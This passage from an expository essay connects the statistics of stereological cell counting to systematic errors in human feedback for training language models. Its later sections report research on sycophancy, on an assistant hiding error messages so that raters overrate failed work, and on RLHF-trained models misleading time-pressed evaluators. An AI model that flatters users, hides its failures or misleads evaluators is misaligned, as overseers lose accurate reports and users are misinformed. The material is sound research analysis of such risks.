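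Tiles with no stained pixels are never selected. Boyce and Gundersen count this as a major advantage, and it saves a lot of work, but it is safe only if the stain marks at least part of every cell. Cells in completely unstained tiles have an inclusion probability of zero, so the estimate will be too low by the number of such cells. Giving every tile a small minimum probability of selection would solve this, but it would mean examining some empty tiles.

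### Stereology as survey sampling

The Horvitz-Thompson estimator works equally well for households and cells. Adrian Baddeley's lecture notes in MaPhySto's *Summer School on Stereology and Geometric Tomography* (2000) present stereology as a spatial version of survey sampling. An organ corresponds to a population, a section to a sample, and the number of cells in the organ to a population total. Roger Miles and Pamela Davy provided the first rigorous statistical basis for stereology in 1976.

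In design-based inference, the organ is fixed and only the positions of the sections and frames are random. In model-based inference, the investigator treats the material as the product of a random process and may cut it anywhere, assuming that the process is homogeneous, meaning that its average properties are the same everywhere. This assumption is reasonable for steel from a continuous roll, and one convenient slice may be enough to estimate the steel's composition. Baddeley thinks the assumption would be imprudent for a kidney or a tumour, because biological organs are highly organised.

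The two approaches also estimate different quantities. A design-based estimate is for the particular kidney being studied, while a model-based estimate is for the average of everything the process might produce. To draw conclusions about rats in general, a biologist still needs a suitable sample of rats, however well the sections within each kidney were chosen.

Cruz-Orive separates model-based methods from methods that assume a particular cell shape, such as a sphere, and calls only the latter "assumption-based". These shape-based methods are generally biased. In a broader sense both kinds are assumption-based, since their validity depends on what the material is like, but they differ in how believable the assumption is. A steelmaker may have good evidence that a roll is uniform, whereas biologists know that most cells aren't spheres.

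The same count can sometimes be justified either by random sampling or by a model of the tissue. Jensen derives the disector formula from a model in which a homogeneous random process scatters the cells, so the position of the sections doesn't matter. A biologist who failed to randomise could use this argument, but would have to defend the claim that the tissue is homogeneous.

### An unbiased estimate can be far from the truth

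A counting method is unbiased if its estimates average to the true count over all the samples it could have produced. The estimate from any one sample can still be wrong. An exercise from the MaPhySto summer school has 11 objects spread over five strips. The investigator takes every second strip from a random start, counts the objects that first appear in those strips and doubles the result. This gives either 10 or 12, with equal probability, and never 11. The method is still unbiased because the average of its estimates is 11.

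Repeating the count from the opposite side turns a 10 into a 12 and a 12 into a 10, so the average of the two counts is always 11. Biologists do something similar when they swap the two sections of a disector and count the bottoms of cells as well as the tops. This swap doubles the volume they examine without extra cutting, though it doesn't normally remove all the random error.

In the proportionator example, the three samples came from the same sections but gave estimates of 224, 124 and 214. Their average is about 187, with a typical random error of 17%. The expert counted in both directions, and the sample included every 25th section pair, so halving the average and multiplying by 25 gives about 2,340 cells in the organ. (The paper prints 2,950, an arithmetic error.) The second sample alone would have given 1,550. Comparing the samples at least shows how imprecise they are.

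Clustering makes the random error much larger. Suppose a region contains 1,000 cells and the biologist examines one tenth of it. If the cells enter the sample independently of each other, the estimate is typically off by about 95 cells. If the cells instead form ten tight clusters of 100, and each cluster independently falls entirely inside or outside the sample, the estimate can only be 0, 1,000, 2,000 and so on. Its average is still 1,000, but it is typically off by about 950, and there is a 35% chance of finding no cells. To reduce this error, the biologist can examine more of the region, or cover the same area with smaller frames placed closer together so that every cluster is partly sampled.

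For cells that are spread more evenly, Ochs and Schipke's rule of thumb is to count 100 to 200 per organ. If the counts vary purely at random, counting 200 cells gives a typical error of about 7%. If the animals themselves differ by 15%, the estimates vary by √(15² + 7²), or about 16.6%. Counting four times as many cells in each animal would reduce this only to 15.4%, so the time is better spent on more animals.

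An unbiased method isn't always the most accurate one for a single organ, because tops are scarcer than profiles. When cells are 20 µm high and sections are 5 µm thick, there are five profiles for every top. From the same sections, a biologist could count 1,000 profiles and apply a correction formula that leaves a bias of, say, 6%, or use the disector to count 200 tops. The random error is about 3% for the profiles and 7% for the tops. With the bias included, the total error of the corrected profile count is also about 7%, so the two methods are about equally accurate for one brain. When results from ten brains are averaged, however, the disector's random error falls to about 2%, while the formula's bias stays at about 6%.

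### The recognition condition

Gundersen's 1986 review makes no assumptions about the shape of the things counted, but it states a "single, absolute requirement" that one must be able to identify on the sections what one is quantifying. For the disector, this includes recognizing when profiles in two sections belong to the same cell.

If an observer overlooks one cell in ten, the average count is 0.9Np instead of Np. Dividing by p gives an average estimate of 0.9N, and counting more sections or animals will not correct the error.

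Mistakes in the look-up section have the opposite effect and can be worse. In 5 µm sections, a cell 20 µm high produces five profiles on average, four of which continue into the section above. Suppose the observer recognises every profile in the reference section but overlooks one in twenty in the look-up section. Each time, a cell that continues upwards seems to end there, and the observer counts a false top. On average each cell adds one true top and 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 false ones, so the estimate is 20% too high. For cells 40 µm high, which have eight such profiles, it is 40% too high. Even with perfectly random sampling, this observer would report more cells in a brain that had the same number of larger cells.

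## Errors that random sampling did not remove from cell counts

The proof behind the fractionator assumes that the biologist knows each cell's chance of selection and that the observer recognises the cells. Cutting, staining and drying tissue can violate both assumptions. In the 1990s biologists argued fiercely about how much this mattered and whether to call the new methods unbiased.

### The dispute over the word "unbiased"

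Coggeshall (1992), in *A consideration of neural counting methods*, argued for the disector as one of only two methods that give unbiased counts. The other, reconstructing every cell from a complete series of sections, is accurate but cumbersome. Mayhew and Gundersen (1996) went further, describing unbiasedness as built into design-based methods. They proposed using the results of these methods as the standard for checking others, and thought that journals should accept no new profile counts. Coggeshall and Lekan wanted researchers to redo or re-evaluate existing profile counts.

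Guillery and Herrup replied in 1997 that every counting method has some bias, because observers get tired, misidentify cells and misjudge borders. Clarke and Oppenheim defended profile counts for objects that are small relative to the section. The arithmetic supports them, because if a biologist counts nucleoli 2 µm high in 10 µm sections, a 20% mistake in the height changes Abercrombie's correction by only about 3%.

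Benes and Lange objected in 2001 that neurons are not randomly distributed. Coggeshall (2001), in *Commentary on the paper by Benes and Lange*, answered that this does not rule out stereology. This is correct because the proof requires the sections and frames, not the cells, to be positioned randomly. Coggeshall agreed that sampling real tissue is difficult and that profile counts might sometimes be useful, but added that meeting all the requirements for profile counts could take longer than using the disector.

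Some of the disagreement arose because advocates used "unbiased" to describe the sampling procedure, while critics were describing the counts that laboratories produced. Williams and Rakic (1988), in *Three-Dimensional Counting*, introduced a close relative of the optical disector and called it inherently accurate. In a 1999 revision, Williams conceded that a "technically" unbiased estimate of local density may still lead to a biased total because of poor staining, uneven shrinkage and many other factors.

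Only a comparison with known cell numbers could show how large the remaining errors were. Coggeshall's group checked the physical disector this way in 1990, but for about a decade nobody checked the optical version, which was easier to use and much more popular. Many advocates thought the mathematics made a check unnecessary, though some of them insisted on one for profile counts.

### Uneven shrinkage inside a section

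Hatton and Von Bartheld (1999), in *Analysis of cell death in the trochlear nucleus of the chick embryo*, compared optical disector estimates with the actual number of neurons in a small cluster that controls an eye muscle. They found the actual number by reconstructing the same kind of tissue from serial sections. The optical disector, used as most guides recommended, gave estimates about 25% too low.

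The knife damages the surfaces of a section, so the guides told biologists to leave a guard zone uncounted at the top and bottom and to put the counting box in between. This precaution caused errors in paraffin and plastic sections, where the neurons lay much more densely near the two surfaces than in the core. Suppose the box covers the middle half of the thickness. The biologist assumes it contains half the cells and multiplies the count by two. If it really contains three eighths of them, the estimate is 25% too low. The sampling is still random, but the calculation uses the wrong inclusion probability.

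In an example from Williams, a section 100 µm thick dries on a glass slide, and its outer 20 µm shrink to 5 µm while an inner 20 µm shrink only to 10 µm. A box 5 µm high then contains the cells from 20 µm of the original tissue near the surface but from only 10 µm in the core, so moving the box between them changes the count by a factor of two.

Hatton and Von Bartheld got accurate estimates when they counted through the full depth of the section. They then found that the number of neurons fell from about 1,600 on day 8.5 of incubation to about 900 at hatching, a loss of 44%. If the 25% undercount had affected only the older embryos, the loss would have looked like 58%.

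Counting the full depth isn't always the right remedy. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number*, a study of chimpanzee visual cortex, found too few cells at the surfaces of the sections instead of too many. The top and bottom tenths of each section contained only about 40% of the average count, so counting the full depth would have made the estimate about 13% too low. Between those layers, density also fell by about 20% from top to bottom. These were frozen sections, in which Hatton and Von Bartheld had found no uneven distribution.

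Later experiments traced the two patterns to different stages of the work. The knife compresses the tissue, which packs cells more densely near the surfaces. Cells can then fall out of the surfaces while the section floats in liquid or is stained and dried. Guard zones protect against the error from lost cells but worsen the error from compression. A biologist therefore has to record the depth of each cell in some trial sections before deciding where to put the box. Stereologists have also published versions of the optical methods that allow for deformation.

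### Lost caps

When the knife cuts close to the end of a cell, it leaves a thin sliver, or cap, in the next section. Caps can fall out, or be too small or faint to see. In theory, missing them doesn't bias the disector. If an observer never sees the last sliver of any cell, each cell appears to end slightly too early, so the observer may count it in one pair of sections instead of the next, but still counts it once.

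Rothman, Borges-Merjane and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a stereological method for estimating particle size and density*, confirmed this by simulation. They scattered spheres at random, made the caps progressively harder to see and applied the disector. Its estimates were unbiased as long as caps were equally hard to see in both sections, even when most of each cap was invisible.

But observers read the two sections differently. They look at the reference section without knowing where the cells are. When they find one, they search for it at the same place in the look-up section, where they are more likely to notice a faint sliver. If they find the sliver, they don't count the cell in that pair. When the sliver's section later serves as the reference section, they look at it afresh and miss the sliver, so they never count the cell.

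An observer can follow a known cell closer to its tip than they can detect an unknown one. Let d be the difference, and let T be the distance between the sections. The count then covers a depth of T − d rather than T, so the estimate is too low by a fraction d/T. If d is 0.5 µm, the estimate is 17% too low with sections 3 µm apart and 33% too low with sections 1.5 µm apart. Moving the sections closer together prevents small cells from being missed between them, but it makes this error larger.

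Rothman and colleagues measured the difference in detection using synaptic vesicles, the sacs in which neurons store transmitter. In one reconstruction, observers who followed a vesicle from image to image could recognise its outline down to about 62% of its full diameter. When they saw the images in random order, the limit was about 82%. A difference of roughly this size made the disector's estimate about 41% too low, and a difference half as large gave errors of 5 to 20% in the simulations.

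Vesicles are about 45 nanometres wide, near the limit of what the microscope can resolve, so the effect is probably smaller for large, well-stained neurons, though it may still matter for small ones. Rothman and colleagues had earlier used the disector to estimate the density of granule cells in images of rat cerebellum. When they re-analysed the images with a method that assumes roughly spherical cells, they got a density 1.7 times higher, and they suspect that lost caps had biased the earlier figure. In their simulations, this method also had a random error two to three times smaller than the disector, because it uses every profile.

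### Stains, cell types and borders

Biologists often mark a type of cell with antibodies, which have to soak into the tissue. In a thick section, the antibodies may stain cells near both surfaces but not reach the centre. *Optical Disector*, from stereology.info, warns that a counting box placed in an unstained centre can cause serious bias. The observer may recognise every stained cell in the box and still miss most of the cells of interest.

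Some cells are hard to classify even when the stain works. Small neurons look like glia, and a fragment of a large neuron can look like either. Danish stereologists who counted neurons in brains with Alzheimer's disease called this the main limitation of their disector counts. Simple miscounting also tends to make counts too low. Williams and Rakic found that people counting through the eyepiece were often off by one or two cells in a frame of twenty, almost always because they counted too few. Marking each cell on a screen largely solved that problem.

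The total also depends on where the region ends. If someone draws the border of a roughly spherical region 5% too far from its centre, the volume is 16% too large, and the count will include cells from neighbouring regions. Anatomists don't all use the same borders. In the basal ganglia literature that Bjerke and colleagues reviewed, 42% of the region names followed a reference atlas and the rest followed some other convention.

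### Disagreements between disector studies

Groups that used the optical disector on the same structure in the same species sometimes reported counts that differed two- or threefold, about as much as profile counts differed from each other. These disagreements have several possible causes, though critics took them as evidence of large biases.

One error that remained was ordinary random error. In 1997 Popken and Farel counted neurons in dorsal root ganglia, clusters of sensory neurons beside the spinal cord. Physical disector estimates agreed well on average with counts of nucleoli, so there was no sign of bias. But the neurons were so unevenly spread that individual estimates from the recommended protocol could be off by up to 50%, and Popken and Farel had to examine many more pairs of sections. Simulations and calibration studies suggested counting several hundred cells instead of the usual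 100 to 200.

Three studies used the optical disector to count neurons in the hippocampus, but got different results for which areas lose neurons in normal ageing. West and Gundersen reported in 1990 that only CA1 does. With a larger sample, West found in 1993 that CA1 lost none, while the hilus lost 31% and the subiculum 52%. Šimić and colleagues found in 1997 that CA1 lost 67%, the subiculum 32% and the hilus none. Small samples may explain some of the disagreement, because healthy people can differ twofold in the number of neurons in a hemisphere. Different borders between the areas may explain some of the rest. The published results don't show how much each contributed.

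The Danish study of Alzheimer's disease found no overall loss of neurons from the cortex, although other researchers had documented severe losses in particular areas, including about half the neurons of the entorhinal cortex. Critics suspected that the sampling had under-represented the worst-affected areas, but even perfectly proportional sampling could give this result. If an area with 1% of the cortex's neurons loses half of them, the total falls by 0.5%, which is undetectable when the number of neurons varies so much between people. The choice to estimate the total may therefore have mattered more than the counting, because even an accurate total can be the wrong quantity for studying a local disease.

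### Counting cells without sections

A newer method, the isotropic fractionator, avoids sections altogether. As *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* describes it, the researcher:

1. dissolves the tissue in detergent, which leaves the cell nuclei floating in liquid;
2. shakes the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread;
3. counts stained nuclei in small samples and scales up to the whole volume;
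4. finds the share of nuclei that contain NeuN, a protein that marks neurons, and multiplies the total by that share.

Dissolving the tissue removes the errors caused by shrinkage, caps and cell shape. Researchers still have to recognize the neurons, and some, such as the mitral cells of the olfactory bulb, don't produce NeuN, the protein used to identify neurons. Researchers also have to cut out the region before dissolving it, so they can't correct a misplaced border afterward, and they can't tell from the liquid where in the region each cell was.

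The isotropic fractionator and stereology have very different sources of error, so agreement between them is better evidence that the counts are accurate than agreement between two disector studies. In the chimpanzee study, stereology, the isotropic fractionator and an automated version of the fractionator gave similar numbers of cells and neurons.

For half a century, most neuroscientists believed that the human brain had about 100 billion neurons and a trillion glia, or ten glia per neuron. According to *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (2016), the new method, the isotropic fractionator, gives fewer than 100 billion glia and a ratio below 1:1. The review also found that the original microscope studies had always supported a ratio of about 1:1, with 40 to 130 billion glia. Better sampling could not have prevented this mistake, because researchers had repeated a number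 that the existing counts didn't support.

Scientific American's *Know Your Neurons* reports that Ben Barres, a glia researcher at Stanford, did not accept the new ratio and remained convinced that glia make up at least 80% of the brain's cells, based on changes in the amount of DNA during development. The ratio also varies by region. Plaza-Alonso, Alonso-Nanclares and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex*, identified more than 13,000 human cells one by one in three-dimensional images and found 1.5 glia per neuron. The cells came from one area of the cortex in three people, so the result is compatible with a lower ratio in the brain as a whole.

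The isotropic fractionator also produced the standard figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that this figure comes from four men, whose brains averaged 86.1 billion neurons with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. The 95% confidence interval for men's average is therefore 73 to 99 billion. The only other such study Goriely found, by Roberto Lent's group, covered five elderly women and gave an average of 67.3 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion.

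The gap of 19 billion is about four times its typical random error, so chance is a poor explanation. The women were older than the men and had lighter brains. Scaling the women's average neuron count up to the men's brain weight would raise it to 78.6 billion, but among the five women, heavier brains did not have more neurons, so Goriely doubts that this adjustment is justified. Another possibility is that one or both laboratories made unidentified systematic errors, for example in dissection. The confidence intervals do not account for such errors.

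Lent (2025) defended the figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, but stressed the difficulty of studying human brains after death and how much depends on specific markers, and recommended using such estimates cautiously. That difficulty explains why the samples are small, but the intervals are still wide.

Estimates for the cortex alone differ even more. Pakkenberg and Gundersen's disector averages are about twice the 10.2 billion neurons from the later study of dissolved tissue. Individual differences are unlikely to explain this gap, because the averages come from 94 and 43 brains. Unless the two groups defined the cortex very differently, at least one group's counts have a large systematic error.

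### How widely biologists adopted the new methods

Design-based counting spread slowly. Coggeshall and Lekan surveyed three neuroscience journals in 1994 and found it in about 5% of the studies that counted cells or other particles. Von Bartheld repeated the survey in 2001 and found it in 3 of 64 such studies. Another 5 used corrected profile counts. Specialists were arguing over which of these two methods had the smaller bias, but 54 of the 64 studies used profile counts with no correction.

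The use of stereology has grown since then. Kipanyula and Sife (2018), in *Global Trends in Application of Stereology as a Quantitative Tool*, found 5,732 biomedical publications that used it between 1966 and 2016, half of them from the last 12 years. In the basal ganglia literature from 1980 to 2018, 39% of the estimates came from stereology. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 5%, because it is a share of estimates instead of studies and covers only one part of the brain. Pakkenberg, Olesen and colleagues (2019), in *Neurostereology*, still complained that researchers frequently used two-dimensional methods.

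Many researchers who called their estimates stereological did not use the sampling that stereology requires. Bjerke and colleagues found that only 22% of the stereological estimates were reported with a statement that sampling was systematic from a random start. For 25%, the researchers had chosen one or a few sections that covered only part of the region. These studies used the disector's counting rule, but the proof of unbiasedness does not apply to them.

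### What the design guarantees

Even a correctly randomised study can have the other errors, and they multiply. If they are independent of each other, then roughly

average estimate = N × b × r × (p_actual / p_assumed)

Here N is the true number of cells, b is the number of cells inside the border as drawn, divided by N, and r is the average number of times the observer counts a cell that should count once. The last factor is the cells' actual inclusion probability divided by the one used in the calculation. If the border takes in 5% too many cells, the observer misses 10% of them, and uneven shrinkage lowers the inclusion probability by a quarter, the average estimate is 1.05 × 0.9 × 0.75 ≈ 0.71 of the true number. The design ensures that the estimates average to N times the product of the three factors, which equals N only if that product is 1. Napper recommends the disector but acknowledges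 that it has potential sources of systematic bias.

The disector still has an advantage over profile counting because it removes the error that depends on cell size. Von Bartheld exposed the 25% error but still preferred design-based methods wherever either kind of method was practical. However, a profile count with a bias of 5% is better than a disector count with a bias of 15%, and a researcher can't tell which count is less biased without measuring the bias.

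Von Bartheld suggested reconstructing a small part of the tissue in every study that needs absolute numbers. The researcher takes five to ten consecutive sections, matches the fragments of at least 100 cells across them so that each cell counts once, and compares the result with the disector's estimate for the same tissue. This can reveal uneven shrinkage and many of the errors from lost caps, but not a misplaced border, because both counts use the same one. If the observer mistakes small neurons for glia, both counts will leave those neurons out.

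## Where systematic errors arise in human feedback

A rater who accepts a false answer because it sounds authoritative fails the recognition condition, as does an observer who mistakes small neurons for glia. Researchers have measured several ways raters err in a consistent direction. Other errors come from the choice of prompts and raters, or from the question raters have to answer.

### Answers that agree with the user

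*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether human raters prefer answers that agree with the user. It used 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out human choices, about as many as a large reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose, though they also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

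In a more direct test, each prompt stated one of 266 misconceptions. Five crowdworkers per prompt chose between an answer that corrected the misconception and one that agreed with it convincingly. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. The crowdworkers couldn't look anything up, and the researchers had picked each answer that agreed with the misconception from 4,096 attempts. However, the crowdworkers were not the users who had stated the misconceptions, and the researchers expected this independence to make the crowdworkers' feedback more reliable.

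Agreeing with a user isn't an error when the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used an automated grader to assess both the user's claim and how far each answer endorsed it. The grader matched human labels about 92% of the time. The "gap" below is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

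| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The overall preference is weak, and part of it is appropriate. But in Chatbot Arena, raters strongly preferred agreement when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter.

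The difference may depend on who judges. Chatbot Arena's voters are users of the site, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers judged as if they had written the requests, and Community Alignment's annotators came from five countries. But the datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the raters.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives two reasons why raters might reward agreement. An agreeable answer can seem kinder, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief. A rater who does share the belief may mistake a false answer for a true one. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. The paper offers this as a conjecture, and Chatbot Arena's result is consistent with it but doesn't prove it. In a related experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial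 Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the model more, and became more convinced that they were in the right.

Models' behaviour is weaker evidence about raters. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent before post-training and present in every version after it. But in post-training, models learn by imitating example answers as well as from preferences, so the ratings may not be the cause.

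### Length and confident tone

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several studies in which annotators tended to choose the longer answer. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), however, chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, human annotators favoured longer answers when the difference in length was moderate and shorter ones when it was very large.

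A preference for length is a bias only if the extra text adds nothing, which is hard to establish. In 99.3% of the human comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer answer was also the one designed to be better. The researchers later asked 12 annotators to compare the best answers with new, longer versions of weaker ones. This still didn't separate length from quality, because the longer versions might have contained more useful analysis.

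The evidence on confident tone is clearer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told models to answer cautiously or authoritatively and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers who judged the answers. The three researchers checked a subset themselves as a reference. This table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

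| Tone requested | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported about 57% as many errors as the researchers did in cautious answers but only 9% as many in authoritative ones, so they ranked the three styles in the opposite order. The researchers knew what they were testing, and they based their rates on roughly 60 answers per style, too few to be sure that authoritative answers really contained more errors. Still, neither problem plausibly explains the gap between the crowdworkers' 2.2% error rate for authoritative answers and the researchers' 24.6%.

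The crowdworkers were told to check facts with Google or Wikipedia, but they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and checking takes time. Their impression of one quality also affected how they judged another. When Hosking and colleagues showed them answers to a different prompt, they marked these as less factual, although an off-topic statement can still be true.

A more recent experiment changed only the hedging. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), adding hedges to every wrong answer and no correct ones cut people's acceptance of the wrong answers from 59% to 34%. When the model placed the hedges, 69% of them fell on wrong answers. Acceptance of the correct answers it hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%, although the differences in this second condition weren't statistically significant. If people respond to hedges whether or not they are warranted, tone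 helps a rater only to the extent that the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

### Faults that raters cannot see

Even a careful rater can only judge what they can see. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. They assume the rater scores an outcome by its expected value, given what the rater sees and believes.

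Suppose a failed installation is worth −10 to the user and an untouched system is worth 0. One assistant fails and leaves the error message on screen, so the rater scores it −10. Another fails in the same way but suppresses the message. The rater sees a clean log and thinks there is an 80% chance that nothing happened and a 20% chance of a hidden failure, so the rater scores it −2. The rater prefers the second assistant, although both did equally badly. More comparisons by raters with the same belief would lead to the same preference.

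Lang and colleagues prove that, when what raters see is fully determined by what happened, a policy that gets the best ratings but is not truly the best must have at least one of two faults. One is "deceptive inflation", in which the policy makes raters overestimate its work more than the truly best policy would. The other is "overjustification", in which the policy sacrifices real value to correct raters' underestimates, for instance by producing needlessly detailed logs. If developers know exactly what raters believe, they can sometimes work out the true values from the raters' choices, but in other cases the choices are consistent with more than one set of values.

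Evaluators can also miss errors when they have too little time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave 35 evaluators three minutes to judge each answer about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Each question had two possible answers, so someone who guessed would accept about half of the wrong ones. Evaluators accepted 41% to 47% of the original model's wrong answers. After the model was trained by RLHF with two different reward models, they accepted 65% and 70% of its wrong answers, which is worse than guessing. Programmers who had ten minutes per program also accepted 18 percentage points more of the wrong programs after RLHF.

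Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the training. The reward models never saw the passage, and the policy saw so little of it that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. When Chandna and colleagues fixed this for one of the reward models and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the policy was exploiting the reward model. They didn't repeat the human study.

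The original experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. Its measurements of the evaluators are more reliable, because the evaluators did have the passage. People with three minutes to check the answers usually accepted the wrong ones, whatever made them persuasive. The rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, which were probably harder than average.

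### Which prompts, pairs and raters enter the data

A rating records one rater's view of one pair of answers to one prompt, and the way raters, pairs or prompts are selected can introduce bias. For example, if most users in a dataset make valid claims, choosing the agreeable answer will usually be right, and the data will contain little evidence of what raters do when users are wrong. The choice of pairs matters because a comparison can't reveal a fault that both answers share. If both repeat the same false statistic, the rater has to choose between them on other grounds.

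Labels can also depend on the rater's attitude towards AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected labels that an AI had suggested. Those with more negative attitudes towards AI made more corrections, including more unnecessary ones. Paying the best performers extra made no meaningful difference. A developer who recruits mainly AI enthusiasts may therefore get different labels from one who recruits sceptics, even for a task with objectively correct answers.

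Selection can be especially strong when developers rely only on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes that users volunteer. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and 80% of them satisfy the user. If 2% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users vote, the developer receives 160 thumbs up and 200 thumbs down, an approval rate of 44%. A new version also satisfies 80% but is more flattering, so 4% of satisfied users now vote. Thumbs up double to 320, and approval rises to 62% although satisfaction hasn't changed.

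The Horvitz-Thompson estimator would correct this if the developer knew the voting rates. In the first case, it would divide each vote count by its voting rate, giving 160 / 0.02 = 8,000 satisfied users and 200 / 0.10 = 2,000 dissatisfied ones. But users decide whether to vote, so the inclusion probabilities are unknown, and for people who never vote they are zero. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, acknowledges that voting behaviour there isn't fully observable and that users may favour a model because it responds faster.

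Correcting for which users vote would still leave errors in their judgement. Lang and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's users vote on its answers without seeing the web pages it has read. Such votes contributed to the flattery in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

### What raters are asked to judge

Developers' instructions to raters partly define what the ratings should measure. Hosking and colleagues told one group of raters to score answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and to consider how happy they would be with each answer as a user. A separate group marked specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

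Raters may care little about facts, or they may not have noticed the errors. The group that marked errors probably missed many too, which would make factual errors seem to matter less than they do. A rater who gives a high score to a pleasing but false answer may be following the instructions.

The task raters are given affects their scores. When raters also had to look for specific errors, their overall scores depended more on those errors. A general preference can also conflict with a specific goal. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that, among answers to clinical questions, those that won more comparisons tended to score worse on safety.

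A forced choice also discards information. It doesn't record how much better the preferred answer is, or whether both are bad, as Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) note in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*. It can also hide differences in what raters value. Suppose 60% of raters always want a brief answer and 40% always want a detailed one. The brief answer wins 60% of comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model scores it ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher. It would do the same if every rater were nearly indifferent and chose the brief answer 60% of the time. With one label per pair and no record of who gave it, a developer can't distinguish these two cases.

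### Why agreement between raters can mislead

Developers often collect several labels for an item and take the majority. This works well if raters err independently. With five raters who are each wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

The error rate falls from 20% to about 6%. But if the raters share a misconception that affects 20% of the items, all five mislabel those items and the majority is still wrong 20% of the time. In the middle column below, a shared misconception makes every rater wrong on 10% of the items, and independent errors on the rest bring each rater's overall error rate to 20%.

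| | Independent errors | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each rater | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong majority, 5 raters | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Wrong majority, 101 raters | almost 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Two raters agree (yes-or-no labels) | 68% | 82% | 100% |

The raters who agree most produce the worst majority labels. A developer who measures quality by agreement would prefer the raters whose errors are fully shared, and might even dismiss the rare rater who recognizes the shared misconception.

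People who all overlook the same errors agree with each other, and Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers are a real example. In the first experiment, their agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which the researchers call good. In the second, similar crowdworkers reported only a small fraction of the factual errors that the researchers found.

Agreement between raters is still a useful measure, because low agreement shows that something is wrong with the labels or the question. High agreement rules out careless labelling, but the raters may still share a mistake or lack firm preferences. In an experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), annotators noticed only 9% of the cases in which the experimenter had secretly swapped their choice.

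### The rater-state hypothesis

Most of the biases above come from the answers or from raters' lasting attitudes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that working conditions could also shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. For example, people who read distressing material for long periods might come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation over ones that move on to practical help.

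Psychological strain from labelling work might change the choices people make when they compare chatbot answers, but this is still a hypothesis. The evidence that labelling causes strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. Nobody has shown that strain changed their choices, or that such a change affected any particular model.

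The paper calculates how large the effect could be. If a fraction f of labels comes from strained raters, and strain raises their probability of choosing the validating answer by δ, the probability of that answer across all labels rises by f × δ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, it rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't remove this increase.

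Shared conditions would also make the labels less informative. If raters work in groups of n and the correlation between their judgements within a group is ρ, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. For 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is about 48. The correlation makes any estimate of the 3-point shift less certain, though it doesn't itself cause the shift. These values are illustrative, and no one has measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

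The proposed audit examines models instead of raters:

1. Researchers write 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, about loneliness, about neutral facts, and about cases on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal.
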